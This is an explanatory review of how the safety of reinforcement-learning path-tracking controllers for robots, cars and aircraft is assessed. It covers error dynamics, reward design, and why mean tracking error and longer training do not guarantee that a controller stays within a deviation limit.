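# Safety verification of reinforcement-learning controllers for path tracking

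## What is a learned path-tracking controller, and when is it unsafe?

A path-tracking controller is software that steers a vehicle along a path that another program, the planner, has already drawn. Delivery robots, cars, aircraft and boats all use one. Several times a second, the controller compares the vehicle's position with the path and sends a steering or speed command. The vehicle's movement then affects the next command. Engineers call the controller and vehicle together the closed loop. For decades, people wrote the steering rule by hand. In a learned controller, a neural network computes the commands, and a training method called reinforcement learning sets the network's parameters, usually by trial and error.

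*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that carries parcels along a sidewalk about 2 m wide. The robot drives at up to 1 m/s and turns at up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second. It must stay within 1 m of its path, a distance called the deviation limit. This limit is generous because it applies to a single point on the robot. If the path runs down the middle of the sidewalk, a robot whose centre is 1 m from the path already has half its body over the edge.

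Hung, Rego and colleagues (2022) explain in *A review of path following control strategies for autonomous robotic vehicles* that trajectory tracking requires the vehicle to be at a given place at a given moment, while path following requires only that it pass through the right places at roughly the right speed. If the robot stops for ten seconds to let someone by, it falls 10 m behind a trajectory timed for 1 m/s, but it is still on its path. The sidewalk limit applies to the robot's position relative to the path, not its timing, so the robot's task is path following, which many engineers also call path tracking.

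### The two errors and how they change

The cross-track error, d, is the distance from the robot to the nearest point of the path. The heading error, θ, is the angle between the robot's direction and the direction of the path at that point. Clark, Hariprasad and Poonawala (2023), in *Provably correct sensor-driven path-following for unicycles using monotonic score functions*, give the standard equations for a wheeled robot:

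rate of change of d = v sin θ

rate of change of θ = ω − v κ cos θ / (1 − d κ)

Here v is the forward speed, ω is the turn rate and κ is the curvature of the path, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. We take d as positive to the left of the path and κ as positive where the path bends left.

The term v sin θ is the sideways part of the robot's motion. At 1 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees, the robot drifts 17 cm a second and, if nothing corrects it, goes from the path to the 1 m limit in just under six seconds. At 30 degrees it takes two seconds. In the lower equation, ω is the turning the controller commands, and the fraction is the turning of the path itself as the robot moves along it. When the two match, the heading error stays constant. The factor 1 − dκ accounts for whether the robot is on the inside or the outside of a bend. On a bend of 2 m radius, a robot 1 m to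 the inside drives a circle half the size, so the nearest point on the path moves twice as fast as the robot. At the centre of the bend, dκ equals 1, every point of the arc is equally near, and the equations break down. Sabaa and Emam (2026), who simulate an electric car in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, check for this beforehand and find that dκ reaches only about 0.54 even at the edge of their 4.9 m corridor.

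The turn rate does not appear in the equation for d, so a controller can change the distance only by first changing the heading, and every correction comes late. At full speed, the delivery robot's tightest circle has a radius of 2 m. If it starts to turn only when it reaches a right-angled street corner, it ends up facing the new direction 2 m off the path, twice the limit. At half the speed it ends up 1 m off. If it keeps full speed but starts turning 2 m before the corner, it cuts the corner and is never more than about 0.6 m from the path. A controller that reacts only to d and θ cannot start the turn early, because both are zero until the robot reaches the corner.

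### Pure pursuit

Pure pursuit, the classical hand-written method, does look ahead. Macenski, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Regulated Pure Pursuit for Robot Path Tracking*, count it among the most commonly used trackers decades after its invention. The controller finds the nearest point on the path, picks a second point a lookahead distance L further on, and steers along a circular arc to that second point. If the second point lies a distance y to the side of the line straight ahead of the robot, the arc has curvature 2y/L². With L = 1 m and y = 0.2 m, the curvature is 0.4 per metre, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s turns at 0.2 radians per second.

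In pure pursuit, a short lookahead makes the robot weave about the path, and a long one makes it return slowly. Macenski and colleagues say that even a well-tuned version overshoots or undershoots in sharp turns, and that nearly all versions drive at a fixed speed, which they call unsafe. Pure pursuit also has no direct feedback from either error. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes a version with a 0.6 m lookahead, which smooths away any wiggle in the path shorter than that. But the whole rule fits on one line, so people can analyse it, which is why Jäger and colleagues use it as the fallback for their learned controller.

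### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a simulated or real vehicle. At each time step, it receives the state, a list of numbers describing the situation, and chooses an action, such as a steering command. It then receives a reward, a number that is high when the vehicle is doing well. The function that turns states into actions is called the policy. An episode is one drive from a starting position to the end of the path, or to an early stop.

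In the simulated car of Sabaa and Emam, the state has 14 numbers, among them d, θ, the speed, and the path's curvature 5, 15 and 30 m ahead. Ten times a second, the policy outputs an action made up of a steering rate and an acceleration. The policy is a network with two layers of 256 units and roughly 70,000 adjustable weights. Nobody can work out from those weights what the car will do on a given bend, as they can from the pure pursuit formula. Looking ahead matters here too, since adding the preview of curvature and target speed cut the car's typical cross-track error (a root mean square, explained below) from 0.459 m to 0.310 m.

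Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, and most methods discount it:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, as in the car, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The network begins with more or less random weights. The program tries actions with some randomness mixed in, sees which ones led to a higher return than expected, and shifts the weights to make those actions more likely. After enough rounds the engineers switch the randomness off and use the policy as it stands.

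In *Learning-Based Path Following Control for an Over-Actuated Robotic Vehicle*, Ultsch, Brembeck and de Castro trained controllers for a simulated research car. One controller trained for 400,000 steps of 0.05 s, or about five and a half hours of driving, which took an hour and forty minutes to compute. Each episode began with a random offset of up to 1.4 m and 24 degrees. Straying more than 2 m from the path was one of the conditions that ended an episode with a reward of −10. Early in training, episodes ended almost at once. Late in training, most ran long but some still ended almost at once, which Ultsch and colleagues attribute to difficult starting positions and randomness in the actions. The 2 m cut-off speeds up learning but gives the policy no practice beyond that distance, and they acknowledge that stopping early can make the controller less robust.

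Some policies learn from recorded data rather than by driving, a variant called offline reinforcement learning. Jäger and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on recordings of conventional controllers. In either case, the software can save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. A checkpoint's training maturity is how far training had gone when it was saved, measured in episodes, steps or iterations. Neither training method identifies when a checkpoint becomes safe to use.

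### A typical reward and what it leaves out

In the last phase of its training, the car of Sabaa and Emam earned, at each step,

r = 0.5 × progress + 0.6 × (v cos θ / 8) − 1.0 × (|d| / 5) − further penalties − 5 on leaving the corridor

Progress is the distance the car gains along the path in one step, divided by the most it could gain. The 8 is the top speed in metres per second, and the 5 under |d| is the largest deviation in metres that the model allows for. The other penalties cover steering, speed error, acceleration and energy use.

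A car that drives at full speed in the right direction earns 1.1 a step from the first two terms. Being 1 m off the path costs 0.2. So the car can run a full metre beside its path and still collect 0.9 a step before the further penalties. The one-off penalty of 5 is worth only 25 steps, or two and a half seconds, of driving 1 m off. (Leaving the corridor also ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, which is probably the stronger deterrent.)

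This formula does not include a deviation limit of 1 m. A designer could add one, with a heavy penalty for crossing it, but training maximises the expected return, and a rare penalty changes that very little. A penalty of 100 incurred once in a thousand episodes lowers the expected return by 0.1, so a policy that gains more than 0.1 by taking corners faster still has a higher expected return. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) places this kind of penalty on the lowest of three safety levels, where the system only encourages the vehicle to respect a limit. At the second level, the vehicle respects the limit with a set probability, and at the third, it always does.

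Other published rewards differ in form but have the same gap. The reward in *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is speed minus distance from the lane centre, with −10 for leaving the track. The speed term keeps the car from scoring well by sitting still in the middle of the lane. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a robot with legs and wheels by minus the distance to a point 1 m ahead on the path. *Reinforcement learning for safety-critical control of an automated vehicle* (Thaler, Rammerstorfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a bell-shaped reward that is highest on the path. It clips the cross-track error at a set value before computing the reward, so straying beyond that value doesn't lower the reward any further.

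Some rewards resemble a limit more closely, but they can be harder to learn from. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a smooth reward with a stepped one that gives 1 inside a tight tolerance, 0.3 inside a looser one and 0 outside both. Most of the policies did worse with the stepped reward.

### Average error, maximum error and safety violation

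The average error of a run is the mean of |d| over its duration. Many papers instead give the root mean square error, the square root of the mean of d², which weighs large deviations more heavily but is still a kind of average. The maximum error is the largest |d| during the run. A safety violation is any moment when |d| exceeds the deviation limit.

Two 100-second drives can have the same average error even if one of them takes the robot over the edge of the sidewalk. Suppose the first robot is 0.2 m off the path throughout, while the second is 0.1 m off for 90 seconds and then 1.1 m off, over the edge, for 10. Both average 0.2 m, so a reward that subtracts |d| gives them the same total penalty, ignoring discounting. Their root mean square errors differ somewhat, at 0.2 m and 0.36 m, but only the maximum errors, 0.2 m and 1.1 m, show that the second robot left the sidewalk.

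In practice, root mean square error and maximum error can rank controllers differently. Of the two learned controllers that Ultsch and colleagues ran on their training path, one had a root mean square error of 1.41 cm and a maximum of 4.19 cm, and the other had 1.60 cm and 3.55 cm. These differences are too small to affect safety, but the distinction matters more when a paper reports only a mean. *TADPO* (2026) reports mean cross-track errors for an off-road vehicle of 0.45 m on a long fast drive and 1.50 m when avoiding obstacles, but these means don't show how large the error got on either drive. Thaler and colleagues judge tracking by a mean square computed from the clipped error, so a very large error counts no more than one at the clip value.

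The maximum also has a weakness, because it covers only the runs made so far, and further runs can raise it but never lower it.

### Three claims about safety

People who call a learned controller safe may mean one of three very different things: that it did well in tests, that it fails with a probability below some number, or that it cannot fail under stated assumptions.

Sabaa and Emam report 0 failures in 30 runs, where a failure meant straying 4.9 m from the path. All 30 runs used the same 52 m S-shaped track, and the car started up to 1.5 m from the path. An operator with a 1 m limit can learn almost nothing from this result because, judging by how evenly the method spreads its starting points, about a third of the runs began outside that limit. When the car started as far as 4.2 m from the path, some runs left the corridor, even with a safety filter added. Applying the 0-in-30 result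 beyond the runs tested requires further argument.

A claim about probability can supply such an argument if it specifies what the probability refers to. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the vehicle to stay in the safe set over the whole time horizon with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk. The whole horizon matters because small risks at each step accumulate. A ten-minute trip at ten steps a second has 6,000 steps, so a robot that commits a violation in one step out of 10,000 would do so on about 45% of trips if the steps were independent. Averages can also hide long violations. A robot allowed an average of one second per trip beyond the limit meets that budget with 99 clean trips and one that includes 100 seconds on the road. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that meeting an expected budget guarantees nothing about a single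 trajectory, and that estimating a probability requires a defined distribution of disturbances and valid sampling from it. For the delivery robot, that means specifying how often it meets sharp corners, wet leaves or a bad starting angle, and a probability estimated for one neighbourhood may not hold in the next.

Testing cannot show that a controller never fails from any starting state in a region, because there are infinitely many such states. Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, prove a result of this kind for a neural-network controller and the same two error equations. They use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every motion, to show that the vehicle settles on the path. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee safety, since the vehicle may swing far from the path before it returns. Safety requires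 a region that the vehicle provably never leaves. The proof assumes a circular path of radius 1, so it doesn't apply to a path with a street corner. It also assumes a fixed speed of 6 and both errors within 0.8 at the start. Finally, it replaces the vehicle's equations with a neural network trained to imitate them, without accounting for the difference between the two.

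## Does more training make the controller safer?

An untrained policy cannot follow a path, so some training has to make it safer. It is much less clear whether more training keeps improving safety once the robot can drive, and whether it reduces the largest deviations from the path as well as the average. Few studies have measured tracking error at more than one stage of training, and their results disagree.

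### One policy trained fully and one stopped early

Jäger and colleagues trained one policy for their delivery robot to completion and stopped training another early so that it would steer badly. They wanted to see whether a supervisor, a component that overrides the policy near the deviation limit, would catch the second policy's mistakes. Their runs of both policies without the supervisor show the effect of the extra training.

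Both policies learned offline from recordings of three conventional controllers driving a simulated robot. The first, regulated pure pursuit, is a version of pure pursuit that slows down for bends. The second, model predictive path integral control, simulates many random command sequences and combines the better ones. The third, the dynamic window approach, compares short circular arcs and drives the one with the best score.

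The learning algorithm, TD3+BC, has two parts. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains the policy alongside a critic network. Given a state s and an action a, the critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return if the robot takes that action and then follows the policy. Training shifts the policy's weights towards actions with higher estimates. Any critic overestimates the return of some actions, and a policy trained this way tends to favour them. TD3 therefore trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, updates the policy less often than the critics, and adds a little noise to the actions when it computes the critics' training targets.

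Overrating does more harm in offline learning, because the robot never tries the overrated action and no bad result ever corrects the estimate. The second part, BC or behaviour cloning, limits the damage through imitation. For each recorded state s and action a, TD3+BC adjusts the policy π to increase

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly. The second penalises departures from the recorded controller's actions, and λ sets the balance between them.

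After training, the simulated robot drove each of two tracks 30 times with each policy. One track follows a cosine curve. The other is a 70 m course of straight segments, each 7.5 m or 10 m long, with sharp corners like those at street intersections.

| Track | Training | Mean error (m) | Largest error (m) | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | Stopped early | 0.838 | 2.875 | 0.784 |
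| Curved | Full | 0.059 | 0.227 | 0.544 |
| Square | Stopped early | 1.092 | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Square | Full | 0.305 | 1.375 | 0.730 |

On the curved track, the fully trained policy's mean error was 14 times smaller than the other policy's, and its largest error was nearly 13 times smaller. On the square track, its mean error was 3.6 times smaller and its largest error was half as large, but the robot still strayed 1.375 m from its path, beyond the 1 m limit.

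Part of the gap may come from speed, since the early-stopped policy drove faster on both tracks and a faster robot needs more room to turn. But speed cannot explain the whole gap, because regulated pure pursuit drove the same tracks at about 0.95 and 1 m/s and never strayed more than 0.734 m from the path. All three controllers that supplied the recordings stayed within 1 m on the square track. The policy that learned from them had a mean error close to that of regulated pure pursuit (0.305 m against 0.271 m), but its largest error was almost twice as big.

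This experiment shows that finishing the training doesn't guarantee that a policy respects the limit, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. But it is weak evidence of how safety depends on training length. Jäger and colleagues don't state how long either policy trained, and two points are too few to tell whether the error fell steadily, levelled off halfway or began to rise again before the end. The 30 runs all use the same trained policy, so another policy trained in the same way might have done better or worse. Jäger and colleagues also report the largest error over all 30 runs, not the number of runs that crossed 1 m, so the square-track figure could come from a single bad corner or from every lap.

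### Nine policies without a trend

An older experiment took measurements at more points during training. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, simulated a ground robot that had no path to follow but had to drive from a circular starting area to a goal 7.5 units away, past two rectangular obstacles. The training penalised collisions.

Gupta and Hwang used a model-based method, in which one network first learns from sampled movements how the robot responds to commands, and the policy then trains with the help of that learned model. They built three models, from 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, and for each model they took policies after 100, 300 and 600 episodes. For each of the nine policies, they computed an envelope of all the positions the robot could reach from its starting area. They counted a policy as unsafe if any part of its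 envelope touched an obstacle.

All nine policies were unsafe. Every envelope cleared the obstacle further from the straight line between start and goal but touched the nearer one. A single bad starting position is enough to fail this test, so Gupta and Hwang also computed the share of starting positions from which the robot gets through safely. That share showed no consistent trend with more episodes or more samples, even though the spread of the models' prediction errors fell by roughly two thirds to three quarters between the smallest sample and the largest. One policy, trained for 100 episodes on the most accurate of the three models, had no safe starting position.

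Each combination of model and training length had only one policy, so chance variation in a single training run could hide a real trend. The result also applies only loosely to path tracking. A robot heading for a goal can shorten its route by passing close to an obstacle, but a path tracker benefits from being near its limit only where it can cut a corner.

### Longer training with and without an adversary

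In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained several policies for each setting, which makes it possible to distinguish the effect of training length from luck. They simulated a small uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan of 2.1 m and a normal airspeed of 21 m/s. It had to follow figure-eight paths in a steady wind of 3 to 7 m/s with added gusts.

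In each iteration, the learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), flies with the current policy and then adjusts the policy's weights, limiting the size of the adjustment. An iteration here covers 16,384 steps of 0.04 s, or about 11 minutes of flight, so 100 iterations take about 18 hours and 500 take 91 hours.

Marquis and colleagues varied the aircraft's aerodynamics during training to prepare the policies for errors in the simulation. The changes were random for half of the policies, while a second network, the adversary, chose them for the other half. The adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns to make the aircraft fly badly, within bounds taken from flight data. They trained four policies for each method and training length, and flew each one 1,000 times against a separate adversary that had been trained against a conventional controller.

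| Changes in training | Iterations | Mean error (m) | Maximum error (m) | Range over the four policies (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.92–9.99 | 6.67 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 | 7.25–10.65 | 5.16 |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 | 9.49–13.00 | 5.56 |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 | 5.78–6.76 | 5.01 |

The maximum error in this table is the largest error in each flight, averaged over all flights, and the range refers to that figure. Control effort measures how much the policy's commands differ from those needed to follow the path in undisturbed air.

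With random changes, five times as much training left the aircraft slightly less accurate, by 0.18 m in mean error and 0.31 m in maximum error. These differences are too small to mean much, because policies with equal training differed by up to 0.97 m in mean error and 3.4 m in maximum error (from 7.25 m to 10.65 m among the four 500-iteration policies). Longer training more clearly reduced control effort. Each of the four longer-trained policies used less effort than any of the four others, and the chance of that would be 1 in 70 if training length had no effect.

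With an adversary, training for 500 iterations instead of 100 reduced the maximum error from 10.85 m to 6.46 m, again with no overlap between the two groups. The worst flights improved too. In the other three settings the aircraft occasionally went 25 m off its path, while the 500-iteration policies from adversarial training rarely exceeded 15 m. After only 100 iterations, however, adversarial training had produced the least accurate policies. Marquis and colleagues think these had not yet converged because they were learning against an opponent that was also learning. A comparison at 100 iterations would therefore have favored training without an adversary, even though adversarial training gave better results at 500.

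In a separate experiment, one more policy was trained against an adversary for 1,000 iterations. Under adversarial changes, its mean error was 2.77 m, a third lower than the 500-iteration group's, but its maximum error was 8.02 m, about a quarter higher. The comparison is weak because it includes only one policy trained for 1,000 iterations, and the test may have used a different adversary. Still, it suggests that the mean and maximum errors can move in opposite directions as training continues.

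### Reward can level off before safety does

Measuring performance at only two or three training lengths misses what happens in between. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the performance of a simulated race car throughout 250,000 steps of training, averaged over five runs per algorithm. The car drove a 2.5 km, 17-turn circuit in Berlin. They measured safety by lap progress, the share of the lap the car completes before it hits something or leaves the track.

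Late in training, the reward had levelled off for all the algorithms Leng and colleagues compared, but lap progress had not. With DDPG, a single-critic predecessor of TD3, progress stayed low and varied widely. PPO did slightly better, which they attributed to its limit on the size of each policy update. Their own method gives the car a racing line to follow and penalizes unstable motion. With this method, the car completed its laps consistently from early in training.

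Part of the mismatch probably arises because the total reward for a lap was divided by the time the car had been driving. Most of the reward comes from being on the track and going fast, so a car that crashes halfway round can have nearly the same average as one that finishes. If an engineer had stopped the DDPG training once the reward was flat, the safety of the checkpoint would have depended on exactly when training stopped.

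A car that finishes every lap may still break other limits. When Leng and colleagues tested the policy from their own method on the Berlin circuit, it exceeded a limit on turning speed, meant to keep the tyres from sliding, about twice as often as a conventional controller did (17.4 against 9.0, on a count adjusted for lap time). Their training schedule also changes the target speed. For the first 200,000 steps, the target is the speed planned for the racing line, and for the last 50,000 it is the highest speed the car can physically reach. A late checkpoint has therefore had more training than an early one, but part of that training was in driving faster.

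A controller can also get worse with more training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies controllers that choose how often to act as well as what to do. In some runs with the DQN algorithm, performance peaked and then the reward collapsed, so the paper reports results for both the best and the last checkpoint of a run. Training on a simulated quadrotor with another algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), was much smoother, and the reward did not collapse.

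Something similar happens in path tracking. *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation* (2025) compares 25 path-tracking policies for a robot that turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. As the spacing between the points that define the path increased from 0.25 m to 1 m, learning began to fail earlier in training. The same number of episodes can therefore produce a working policy at one spacing and a failed one at another.

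Keeping the best checkpoint protects against a collapse, but "best" usually means highest reward, and that checkpoint may not have the smallest deviations. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest measured maximum deviation can also mislead, because its result may just be luck. Algorithms that look equally safe at the end of training can differ earlier. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of learning under safety limits, two algorithms had similar violations once training had converged, but during training one had violated the limits less on every task where either did. An engineer who could train only briefly would probably have received a safer policy from that one.

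### Why longer training may not reduce the largest errors

Training increases the expected return, so it reduces large deviations only as far as the reward depends on them. Marquis and colleagues use this to explain their result with random changes. Their reward penalises rapid changes in the commands rather heavily, and they suggest that longer training made the controller fly more smoothly but slightly less accurately. The drop in effort supports this explanation, but they did not test it directly by retraining with a lower penalty to see whether the accuracy returned.

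Their formula contains another reason why the maximum might not improve. For each of the three position coordinates, the aircraft earns

0.5 × e^(−0.37 × error)

per step, with the error in metres. If the error in one coordinate grows from 0 to 2 m, the aircraft loses 0.26 per step. If it grows from 8 m to 10 m, the aircraft loses less than 0.014, about a twentieth as much. So once the aircraft is far from its path, a slightly smoother command can be worth more than getting two metres closer. Nobody has shown that this is what kept the maximum error up, but a reward of this shape gives training very little reason to bring it down.

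A lack of data on how to return to the path may also matter. A policy that tracks well seldom strays far, so it produces little of this data, and each PPO update uses only flights by the current policy. Suppose an early policy spends 20% of its time beyond the deviation limit and a trained policy 0.1%. With 16,384 steps per iteration, the early policy generates almost 3,300 steps beyond the limit and the trained policy about 16. Each update also changes weights that the network uses far from the path, so its behaviour there can get worse without much data to correct it.

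Algorithms that store past experience have this problem to a lesser degree. The race car's memory holds 200,000 steps. If new steps replace the oldest ones, as is usual, the first 50,000 are gone by the end of training, including the clumsiest driving and probably many of the excursions. In offline learning, the data never change. If the conventional controllers in the recordings of Jäger and colleagues rarely strayed far, their policy was trained on few examples of returning from 1.2 m away, and training longer on the same recordings would not have added any.

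The aircraft results fit this explanation. More iterations cut the maximum error under adversarial training, in which an adversary keeps pushing the aircraft into difficult situations however good the policy becomes. But an adversary also changes other things, including which of the policy's weaknesses training has to correct. A direct test would train two groups of policies for equally long, start some of one group's episodes far from the path, and compare the two groups' largest errors. Neither Marquis nor Jäger and colleagues ran such a test. Ultsch and colleagues used random starting offsets, which give the policy practice away from the path throughout training, but they did not compare them with starts on the path.

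Gupta and Hwang also mention that training might get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, although a very different policy would do better. They list this and poorly chosen training settings among several possible causes, but did not test any of them.

A TD3 policy for an underwater vehicle may well have been stuck in a local optimum. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026) trained this and other policies to follow an L-shaped pipeline at a set distance. The TD3 policy kept that distance on the straight section more accurately than any of the nine other controllers tested, with a root mean square error of 5.5 cm. But it stopped at the corner and failed to reach the end of the pipeline in all 30 test episodes. Policies from PPO and a related algorithm, trained with the same reward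 in the same simulation, finished every time, so the task was learnable.

A policy could get stuck like this because stopping at the corner keeps the error small, while a clumsy first attempt at the turn would make it larger. More training helps only if random variation in the actions produces a turn that brings more reward than stopping. Chin and colleagues tested one checkpoint per algorithm, so they cannot say whether more training would have got their TD3 policy past the corner.

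### How much depends on the training run

Chance is the best-documented reason for the lack of a clear trend. Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, choose the starting positions and vary the actions, and a number called the seed determines these random numbers. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different policies, which can differ greatly in safety.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested reinforcement-learning algorithms on a simulated car in traffic. One of their algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian, sets a limit on collisions and other violations and keeps raising the penalty while the policy exceeds it. They used it to train ten policies in dense traffic, each for a million steps, and tested each policy on 50 drives. A drive counted as a catastrophe if its violations exceeded four times the limit. The catastrophe rate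 was 14% for the best policy and 60% for the worst. In lighter traffic on a smaller map, the rates for five policies ranged from 6% to 36%.

Luck in the test drives cannot account for this spread. With 50 drives per policy and an average rate of 32%, luck alone would give the ten rates a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, but the actual figure was 12. Fixing the seed doesn't help much either. Tetteh and Fleming trained a variant of the algorithm twice with the same settings, and the overall catastrophe rate on the four dense-traffic seeds common to both sets of runs differed by 11.5 points.

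Safety varies just as widely in path following. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a winding path while staying within 1.8 m of the middle of its lane. The path swings out to 2.5 m, so the vehicle must sometimes leave it to stay safe. They trained each algorithm with ten seeds and tested every resulting policy in 1,000 episodes. With a version of SAC that adjusts its penalty as PPO-Lagrangian does, the vehicle stayed within its limits throughout 30% of all test episodes. For a typical seed, the estimate was 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 67%. Even ten training runs therefore gave little indication of how safe the next one would be.

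Differences of this size could easily hide the effect of training length in a study with one policy per setting, like those of Jäger and of Gupta and Hwang. To separate the two, researchers would have to train with many seeds, save several checkpoints in each run, and measure the largest error and the rate of safety violations at each checkpoint. Marquis and colleagues come closest, with four policies at each of two training lengths. Yun and colleagues used more seeds and reported the worst violation for each algorithm, but they tested only one checkpoint per seed.

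The spread between runs also matters to anyone who operates such a robot, because a test result applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. If the manufacturer retrains the policy, even with the same algorithm, number of episodes and other settings, the new policy needs its own tests.

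## Why is a small average error not evidence of safety?

Papers on learned path tracking usually report a mean or root mean square error, which is often small. In an early example, *Deep Deterministic Path Following* (Hess and Ljungbergh, 2021) used DDPG to train a simulated car for 5,000 episodes, each on a new random path 400 m long. The policy received the positions of the next 25 points on the path, a metre apart, and chose the steering angle and acceleration. The trained car then drove ten new random tracks once each, with a mean cross-track error of 0.115 m and a maximum of 0.641 m.

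The mean error was a poor guide to the maximum on these tracks. The error of 0.641 m occurred on a track with a mean of 0.113 m, slightly better than average. Another track had a higher mean, 0.141 m, but a maximum of only 0.320 m. Across all ten tracks, the correlation between mean and maximum was about 0.33, so the mean accounted for roughly a ninth of the variation in the maximum. With only ten tracks, that figure is very rough. The reward may have contributed, because the car received the same −1 for every step spent more than 0.2 m from the path, whether it was 0.21 m or 1.9 m away, until the episode ended at 2 m.

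Hess and Ljungbergh never tested the policy on a real car, and they call their simulator rather simplistic. They value the low maximum error because a path follower must never stray too far from the path. But they also say their policy is inherently hard to analyse, and they end by asking whether anyone can ever guarantee that it always behaves well.

### What follows from a small mean

Drives with the same mean error can differ even more than the two in the first section. A robot that is 0.05 m from its path 98% of the time and 2.55 m from it the other 2% has a mean error of 0.10 m, the same as a robot that is always 0.10 m from its path. On a ten-minute trip, the first robot spends 12 seconds well off a 2 m wide sidewalk.

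Markov's inequality gives the exact limit on what a mean can rule out. For any quantity that is never negative, such as |d|,

share of time with |d| at or above L ≤ (mean of |d|) / L

A robot can have a small average error and still stray far from the path for short periods. If it spends a share p of its time at least L from the path, that time adds at least p × L to the mean. The fully trained delivery robot had a mean error of 0.059 m on the curved track, so based on the mean alone, it could have been 1 m or more from the path for up to 5.9% of the time, or 35 seconds in a ten-minute trip. It stayed within 0.227 m, but we know that only because Jäger and colleagues recorded the maximum. The mean would have to be below 0.17 mm to rule out even one step at 1 m among the 6,000 steps of a ten-minute trip.

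The root mean square error gives a somewhat better bound. By the same inequality applied to d², the share of time at or beyond L is at most the mean square error divided by L². Sabaa and Emam's car had a root mean square error of 0.314 m on its S-shaped track, so its error could still have been 1 m or more for almost 10% of the time.

Neither bound limits how far the vehicle goes during that time. Its speed does set a limit, though a loose one. The cross-track error can't grow faster than the vehicle moves, so an excursion to a distance D and back takes at least 2D/v seconds, and it adds at least D²/v to the error summed over time. For a trip of duration T, this gives

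D ≤ √(v × T × mean error)

At 1 m/s, a vehicle with a mean error of 0.059 m could stray almost 6 m from the path during a ten-minute trip and more than 14 m during a one-hour trip. The same mean error allows larger deviations on longer trips.

A large mean error is more informative than a small one, because if the mean exceeds the deviation limit, the maximum must too. The early-stopped delivery policy had a mean error of 1.092 m on the square track, so the robot must have exceeded its 1 m limit.

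### Rare penalties in the average return

Training has the same problem, because the expected return is also an average. A penalty of 100 for a violation on one journey in 1,000 lowers the expected return by only 0.1. Suppose the return per journey averages 500, with a standard deviation of 20 because some paths and starting positions are harder than others. The average return over n journeys then has a standard error of 20/√n, so it takes 40,000 journeys to reduce it to 0.1. An engineer watching the return during training would not notice the violations.

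The learning algorithm has more information than the engineer because it attributes each reward to the particular actions that came before it. A penalty of 100 stands out clearly on the journey where the violation happens. But if each update uses 100 journeys, about nine in ten updates contain no violation. Those updates can still make the policy take corners faster, and their data contain no violation penalty to discourage this.

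*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves, for a type of reinforcement learning that also rewards keeping many actions open, that a large enough penalty for violations keeps the optimal policy's risk below any chosen level. But training only approximates the optimal policy, and a heavier penalty doesn't make violations more frequent in the data. With a penalty of 100,000, violations would lower the expected return by 100, but the standard deviation of a journey's return would rise from 20 to about 3,200.

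Penalties can work if someone finds the right size. In one experiment in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated humanoid robot had to squat without going too low. PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as an algorithm designed to respect the limit and performed the task about as well. But the right size depended heavily on the task, and there was no clear way to choose it beforehand. When the researchers raised the penalties for a drone that had to avoid obstacles, training became unstable.

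### Late violations count for less

Discounting shrinks penalties that lie far ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its full value. For a delivery robot that acts ten times a second, 500 steps take 50 seconds.

Discounting probably matters little at a street corner, because the commands that make the robot overshoot come only a second or two before the violation, so the penalty keeps more than 80% of its weight. It matters more if the designer writes the safety requirement itself as a discounted sum over the whole trip, because a violation near the end then hardly counts.

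*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that, without discounting, a limit on the average number of steps beyond the safety limit can guarantee a low probability of violation. If the expected number of such steps is at most δ per trip, then by Markov's inequality at most a share δ of trips can contain any. This requirement is very strict. At ten steps a second, guaranteeing violations on at most 1% of trips requires the robot to average no more than one millisecond beyond the limit per trip. The requirement is also stricter than necessary. A robot that goes beyond the limit for ten seconds on one trip in 200 meets the 1% target, with violations on only 0.5% of trips, but fails the requirement because its average is 50 milliseconds.

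With discounting, the guarantee weakens from δ to δ × κ, where for a trip of N steps

κ = (1 − γᴺ) / (N (1 − γ) γᴺ⁻¹)

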